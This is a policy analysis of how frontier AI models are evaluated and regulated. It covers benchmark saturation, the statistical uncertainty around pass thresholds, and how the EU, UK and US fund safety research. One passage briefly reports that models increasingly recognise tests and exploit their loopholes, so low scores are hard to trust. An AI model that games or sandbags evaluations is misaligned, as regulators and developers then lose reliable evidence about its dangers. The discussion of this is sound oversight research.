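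### One model, several scores

Results also depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's abilities. Project Zero's better tools greatly improved models' scores on a hacking test, but much smaller changes can matter too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company updated its set-up for a virology test to let newer models use their adjustable reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 had scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 with the old set-up, by 0.59 to 0.56, but Mythos 5 scored higher with the new one, by 0.59 to 0.55.

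Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter. That is reasonable for its own decision, because both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.22. But if a law had set a threshold of 0.57, the update would have moved one model below it and the other above.

Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a thousand multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The model refused 666 of them, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Even if it answered every other question correctly, it could score only 33 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by running several of its biology tests on a version without safeguards, but outsiders can do the same only if the developer gives them that version.

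Human judges disagree as well. Anthropic asked experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. Two of the chemistry experts thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while another gave it 0.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. This makes low scores harder to trust. A fixed public test written into law would probably be among the easiest to recognise.

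### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is *saturated* when its scores can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 widely used benchmarks and judged 29 of them highly saturated. The share was 43 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the benchmarks kept theirs secret.

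The count of 29 is uncertain. When the researchers tried other reasonable settings in their formula, more than half of the benchmarks moved to a different category, usually the next one up or down, but the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same.

Hacking tests have become too easy for new models especially quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in ..." The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newest models had saturated the British AI Security Institute's own set of cyber tests by the time of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

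According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some observers thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar hacking abilities, partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the available tests and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. But the version that Anthropic released to selected partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks.

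Saturation, when models score near the maximum on a test, is welcome if they have truly mastered a harmless task. If the test is for a dangerous ability, saturation is a warning, and the test can no longer measure how much that ability is growing.

Weaknesses in a test give developers a reason to disregard its result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, although the second would apply equally to a reassuring score. Because no law fixed the test and the threshold, Anthropic could decide how much weight to give the test after seeing the result. Such a law would have required the company to add safeguards on weak evidence.

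### Why a 65 percent threshold would not work

Even a valid, fresh and well-run test gives an uncertain score. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 65 percent of a certain kind of hacking task. A developer tries its model on 100 such tasks, and it completes 60. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

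The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be between 50 and 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The test can't show whether the model is above or below the threshold. The table gives the chance that models of different ability would score 65 percent or more.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching the threshold with 100 tasks | With 1,000 tasks |
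|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 65% | 55% | 51% |
| 70% | 88% | over 99.9% |

With 100 tasks, nearly one in five models whose true score is 5 points below the threshold would score above it, and about one in eight whose true score is 5 points above it would score below it. A developer that could repeat the test and report only one result would have an even better chance of reporting a score below the threshold.

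A test needs about 370 tasks for a score of 60 percent to rule out a true success rate of 65 percent. Many serious tests are much smaller. Cybench, a well-known set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks, and Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview. With 35 tasks, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. More tasks would reduce this error but would not correct for testers' failure to draw out a model's full ability.

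Regulators could make the developer bear the uncertainty by requiring the safeguards unless the whole 95 percent range lies below 65 percent. On 100 tasks, the model would then have to score 55 percent or less to avoid them. A developer that thought this unfair could pay for a larger test.

Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one, barely above that level, and 0.87 on the other. The company considered these scores alongside its other evidence and kept the protections it already used for models that might help someone make a known weapon. A rule with a single threshold would leave less room for such judgement.

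### Wait for better tests, or start now?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because national and international standards were still developing. The alliance also feared that the state would add another set of rules for companies to follow. Microsoft had likewise warned in 2025 that parts of the Code could lock in current methods.

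Their case is strongest where a rule would name a particular test. Suppose a law required the university team's cyberattack test and a model passed because the testers gave it poor tools. Hospitals and officials might then trust the model more than if nobody had tested it. The law would also discourage work on better tests. A developer that had run the required test would get no legal benefit from running a second one, so researchers with an improved version would struggle to find anyone willing to use it.

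The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes the other side in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It concludes that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and lists independent verification and safety evidence before release among the gaps in Britain's approach. OpenAI supported both Californian laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

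Duties can also help immature methods improve. If every frontier developer had to report how many attempts it made, which tools it gave the model and how uncertain the result was, officials could compare methods across companies. Evaluation teams would find it easier to get money and staff, and test designers would have customers. Similarly, the FDA built up much of its expertise in evaluating medicines only after Congress gave it that duty.

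State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, one of the Californian laws, seems to be counting on something similar. According to his office, the law directs the state to convene working groups to help identify safety standards. It therefore doesn't depend on good standards already existing.

Delaying rules doesn't ensure that evaluation methods improve. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked basic statistics, even though they were developed when almost no laws specified how to test a language model.

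The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. Current evaluation methods are too unreliable for a law to specify a single test and pass mark. Their unreliability is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to test their models, report how uncertain the results are and how they elicited the models' capabilities, and let outsiders check the work. These requirements would stay useful when the tests changed, and developers could meet most of them now.

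### Is freezing already visible?

Developers still use old tests. Desai and colleagues checked recent commercial releases for the benchmarks they had studied. MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, appeared in releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic between December 2025 and February 2026, although leading models had scored around 90 percent on it since 2024. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still has a section on BBQ.

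No rule requires BBQ or MMLU, so developers keep using them out of habit, not because regulation has locked them in. Reusing an old test lets readers compare a new model with earlier ones, but the habit also shows that a weak safety test can stay in use for years even when no law requires it.

The history of Cybench is more encouraging. According to AI World, Anthropic declared the test saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The company still reported Cybench results for its next major model, Mythos Preview, which completed every challenge it tried, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card. By September, Anthropic had dropped Cybench from its list of cyber evaluations and was relying on harder tests such as ExploitBench.

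Anthropic also plans to drop a biology test from future system cards. The test checks whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory, because the automatic grading can reject valid approaches and accept useless ones. It reported the September result "for completeness".

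A test may stay in use only because a document lists it. The closest example is in one of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. In its discussion of systemic risk, the framework lists TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE as tests of a model's tendency to produce false or misleading content. GLUE dates from 2018 and tests basic language understanding, so it provides very little evidence about whether a modern model could manipulate voters. The framework itself notes that few public benchmarks target frontier risks. Such a list could become harder to change now that laws such as SB 53 make frameworks binding. But the list doesn't show that the company still runs these tests or relies on them.

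There is little evidence that rules freeze evaluation methods in place, and no public case of a frontier developer keeping an outdated safety test because a rule or an auditor demanded it. This is only mildly reassuring, because enforcement and audits have barely begun and the model reports that would show such a case are confidential.

### How a rule can let go of an old method

Lawmakers have several ways to keep a rule from requiring outdated evaluation methods, but each makes it harder for companies to know what they must do to comply.

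| Device | How it works | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art duty | Developers must use methods at the forefront of research, whatever those are at the time | A developer can't be sure in advance that officials will accept its choice |
| Scheduled review | Officials must reconsider the text by a fixed date | Low between reviews, but companies may postpone investment as the date approaches |
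| Equivalent-method clause | The rule lists a method but accepts another that works as well | Low for users of the listed method; others must prove equivalence |
| Expiry date | A named test stops counting after a set time, or once models have mastered it | The date is clear, but nobody knows what comes next if no replacement is ready |
| Technical annex | Legislators set the duty and an expert body updates the list of methods | Requirements can change without a vote, so companies must follow the updates |
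| Licensed private verifiers | The state licenses private bodies, which choose their own methods | Two verifiers may judge the same model differently |

The Code uses this device, but no public decision yet shows how the AI Office will judge whether a test is good enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers partly set the definitions that the office uses to enforce the rules. For example, developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A developer that stopped the university team's test after 100 attempts would then have to present that as a choice, and officials could compare it with what its rivals did.

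The Code is due for review at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027. That is fast compared with banking rules, but more than 40 percent of the benchmarks under two years old in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were already saturated. Revision also takes time, as the first version needed about nine months of drafting and four rounds of feedback. The timetable is workable because the Code names no particular test, but it would be too slow if the Code listed specific ones.

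Clauses that allow **equivalent methods** have the longest record of these devices, and the results are mixed. Aircraft software companies were slow to replace tests with mathematical proof under the DO-178B standard, while many drug companies switched to the substitute for the old heart-rhythm study once regulators had explained what they would accept. The Code has such a clause for security measures. Writing one for evaluations would be harder because tests with the same label often rank models differently, so a developer can't easily prove that two tests are equivalent.

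No major AI rule seems to set an expiry date for a named test, largely because the rules rarely name tests. The nearest proposal comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who want designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. A law could similarly make a test lapse once the five best models are statistically indistinguishable on it. The law would need to keep a general duty to evaluate, or developers would have no obligation between the old test and the new one.

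The AI Act lets the European Commission amend some of the Act's technical annexes as technology develops. Texas does something similar by referring to the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile. This approach works only if the expert body keeps publishing, and NIST's misuse guidance is still a draft.

An international network of government institutes could supply material for an annex on evaluation. The network finished its first best-practice document in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, but companies don't have to follow it. In October, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements and hoped best practice could later inform formal standards.

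California's SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state approves private verifiers that have suitable expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. The state has until January 2028 to certify them, so they have no track record yet. The companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers.

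The verifiers may examine paperwork more than models. An earlier version of SB 813 included assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Xinhua reports that the final laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts whether California should also set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

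Keeping verifiers independent will also be expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A verifier with a smaller budget would depend on the developer even more, unless the state or a shared industry fund paid for the computing.

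## Does regulation redirect safety research and its funding?

Rules draw on safety research and also influence what researchers work on next. Suppose the university team that built the cyberattack test is planning its research for the next three years. A regulator might pay it to write a harder test, an auditing firm might hire two of its members, or a developer might offer it free use of a new model. The team might also pick a topic simply because officials have said they need help with it.

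### The EU pays for tests

The clearest case of a law leading to funding for safety research is a €9.08 million tender from the EU's AI Office. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites the articles of the law that let the office monitor companies, evaluate models and demand changes, and explains that the office needs outside help to do so. Four of the six lots cover the risks that the Code requires companies to assess. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the amounts.

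| Lot | Amount |
|---|---|
| CBRN risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with officials to write scenarios and set thresholds. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same scheme, and draft a standard procedure for assessing and reporting the risk. They also brief the office on new models and incidents, and run red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

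Some of this work fills gaps. OpenAI's compliance document has no risk tiers for manipulation, and the lot on manipulation should produce thresholds for that risk. But the new tests will be private to the Commission, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the tests or building on them.

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, warned that the same consultants usually win such tenders because they know the paperwork, regardless of how much they know about AI. The results were better than this warning suggested. The CBRN lot went to a group of safety organisations led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors include the Centre for the Governance of AI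 (GovAI). The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code. It is working with academics from Leiden and Oxford, among others, until the end of 2028.

### A study that exists because of the Code

The Code has also created work for lawyers and governance researchers. Its Commitment 8 requires companies to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk and to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a study solely on how companies should interpret this commitment.

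The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the commitment it treats as least clear, which divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company might be unsure, for example, whether the executive who manages cyber risk can also provide assurance about how well the company manages it. The study interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

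Companies seem to need help with risk governance. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Older industries solved much of this problem long ago, so a legal study can adapt their solutions within months. Safeguards against loss of control can't be adapted this way because researchers are still developing them.

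### British grants and American philanthropy

The British AI Security Institute has funded more speculative work. Its Alignment Project pays for research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The project's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Both goals are about making models safer, while the EU tender is mainly about measuring how dangerous models are.

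The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about £450,000 per project. A group of economists is applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Two Stanford researchers are developing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

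The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The institute's *Grants* also describes an earlier scheme that chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids.

Britain doesn't require frontier developers to test their models, so a legal duty to test can't explain these grants. The government's reasons were partly commercial, since it hopes people will use AI more if they trust it. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the wider package to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during testing.

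The largest recent grant in the United States was philanthropic. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The full grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*.

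### Jobs, suppliers and access to models

Regulators also compete for researchers. The British AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it has hired over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the AI Office's safety staff also have technical backgrounds. The European Commission (2026) advertised in July 2026 for more technology specialists to help it supervise companies.

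Governments often lose the competition for experts. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, has warned that EU member states are short of money and are losing experts to technology companies that pay more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

A government that can't hire enough people can buy their work instead. SecureBio (2026) describes its share of the EU tender as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the American centre at NIST. In 2025 the British institute bought help with tests of hacking and autonomous behaviour (UK government, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*). It also paid about £64,000 for a review of its risk assessment methods (UK government, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*). Illinois's yearly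 audits and the White House accord should create many more customers for such work, and research groups that offer finished tests will find buyers more easily than those with promising theories.

Access to models can be as valuable as money. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That is more than the new public money for the AI Security Institute. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on those companies' models. A team could use them to test how much a leading model helps biologists, but not to train small models from scratch and study how bad behaviour develops.

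The hardest influence to measure is researchers' own wish to be useful. Stelling and colleagues say they scored safety frameworks partly because the frameworks play a growing role in legislation, and suggest that gaps shared by many companies could guide future research. Martino Lena designed a taxonomy of developers' choices for the AI Office. These researchers clearly had regulators in mind, but others may choose a topic for its own sake and mention a law afterwards to make the work look relevant.

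### Has the mix of research changed?

Counts of people working on AI safety are rough. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed AI safety organisations and estimated how many full-time staff each had. He estimated that technical staff grew from 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while staff in non-technical work, such as policy and governance, grew from about 100 to 500. The non-technical share of the field therefore rose from a quarter to nearly half.

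Regulation plausibly caused some of that growth, since governments were writing the AI Act and its Code during those years. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also made far more people worry about AI, and philanthropic funders expanded their spending on policy. The totals also put people who test models and people who try to make them safer in the same category of technical staff.

Counting papers can separate those two groups better. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by safety approach. The papers date from January 2022 to July 2024, so they could serve as a baseline for the EU rules but can't show the rules' effect. They also leave out research the companies did not publish.

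Neither count isolates the effect of regulation. A better study would sort papers and grants by topic over several years and compare risks that the Code names with similar risks that it doesn't. If work on manipulation grew much faster after July 2025 than work on, say, emotional dependence on chatbots, the Code would be a likely cause. The study would also have to allow for changes in the models, because research on hacking would probably have grown as models got better at hacking, even without a law.

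### Does testing crowd out work on making models safer?

The case for letting regulators influence research is that some useful problems attract few academics. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on how to audit AI developers, because the two highest levels of assurance they propose aren't yet technically feasible. For example, an auditor may need to verify a claim about a model's training without seeing the company's secrets. Problems like this matter mainly to people who check on companies, so a rule that creates auditors gives more people a reason to solve them.

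Such research also has a ready user. The AI Security Institute tells applicants to its Challenge Fund that it could use their results when it tests real models and advises governments. Without this user, the university team might publish a better cyberattack test and wait years for a developer to notice it.

The worry is that measurement will take the money and people needed to make models safer. Even a perfect test for deception would not make a deceptive model honest. The founders of Resolution, first called Sequent, come close to this position. According to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), they think "alignment is not on track" and want to pursue neglected approaches that could give people more confidence in the safety of very advanced AI. However, they don't blame regulation for the neglect.

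Recent funding gives the worry only limited support.

| Funding | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU tender, work from 2026 to 2028 | €9.08 million | Measuring risks |
| Alignment Project, grants announced February 2026 | £27 million | Making models safer |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, July 2026 | $160 million | Making models safer |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million | Both, since the institute tests models and funds research |

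The table covers only a few large awards and omits developers' spending on their own research, which could change the conclusion. But the one fund that clearly exists to enforce a law is the smallest in the table. Testing models and making them safer also partly overlap. For example, the British institute's attacks on OpenAI's safeguards led OpenAI to strengthen them.

A related complaint is that public funders want results too soon. Resolution's founders expect a lot from theory and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" (Resolution). A contractor that must give the AI Office regular briefings and run tests on demand has little time to look for proofs. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A mathematician whose main idea fails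 after eight months could struggle with these reports, and a small nonprofit may not have enough savings to wait for payment.

Still, the same project funded work in mathematics and learning theory, so milestones don't rule out basic research. What the milestones require probably matters more than the payment schedule. For example, a funder could let researchers meet a milestone by explaining clearly why an approach failed.

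### New money or the same researchers?

Public money adds to safety research only if it pays for work that nobody would have done otherwise. The Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose such research, but every applicant has an incentive to say that their project qualifies.

The Alignment Project, which received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, offers better evidence. The institute shortlisted 101 applications but funded only 60. Some of the grants went to economists and other specialists from outside the usual safety organisations. There were apparently more researchers willing to do alignment work than money to fund them, so the new grants probably brought in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

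The EU tender looks different, because the winners of the CBRN lot were established groups that already did similar work. But the tender could hardly crowd out alignment research in general. If a researcher costs €150,000 a year including overheads, the whole tender would fund about 20 people for three years, or roughly 3 percent of McAleese's estimate for technical staff. The CBRN lot would fund four people, shared among six organisations.

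Regulation could still strain biological testing, because few people understand both dangerous biology and language models. SecureBio now works for the European Commission and Anthropic, after winning its American contract. If it can't hire more of these specialists, it can test for a new customer only by making an existing one wait. New money would then raise the price of biological tests more than the number of tests done.

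The tender's funds come from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. That programme already supported other digital projects, so the tender may have increased spending on AI safety without increasing total public spending.

Resolution shows how researchers can move without the field growing. Its founding team includes Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, and others from the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. The government had promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. The institute later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and their departure may not have been the cause. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and plans to pass a small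 part of its grant to other researchers, so the field may still gain overall.

### Who the researchers depend on

Public funding can make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to the usual arrangement, where a company pays its own auditor, and a contract with the AI Office is one. Under such a contract, FAR.AI can report that a developer's model is dangerous without losing that developer as a customer.

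However, research funded by a regulator depends on that regulator. A group that built the Commission's official test would find it awkward to publish a paper showing that the test doesn't work. Some of the contractors, including GovAI and SaferAI, also have staff who contributed to the Code. Their knowledge of the Code is valuable, but the AI Office would be wise to ask other people to review the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. The Commission could apply similar rules to its contractors.

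Developers can also influence publicly run research. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. The project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who is also on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not affect the choice of projects. The institute controls the selection, which protects individual decisions, but people running a fund may still avoid topics that would embarrass a donor they hope will give again.

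Companies can also shape research by influencing the rules. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged in 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting of the Code, while some 350 civil society groups, academics and European businesses had fewer chances to take part. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunities. If the campaigners are right, the companies influenced both their own duties and the research that the AI Office buys, because the Office now buys research on risks named in the Code.
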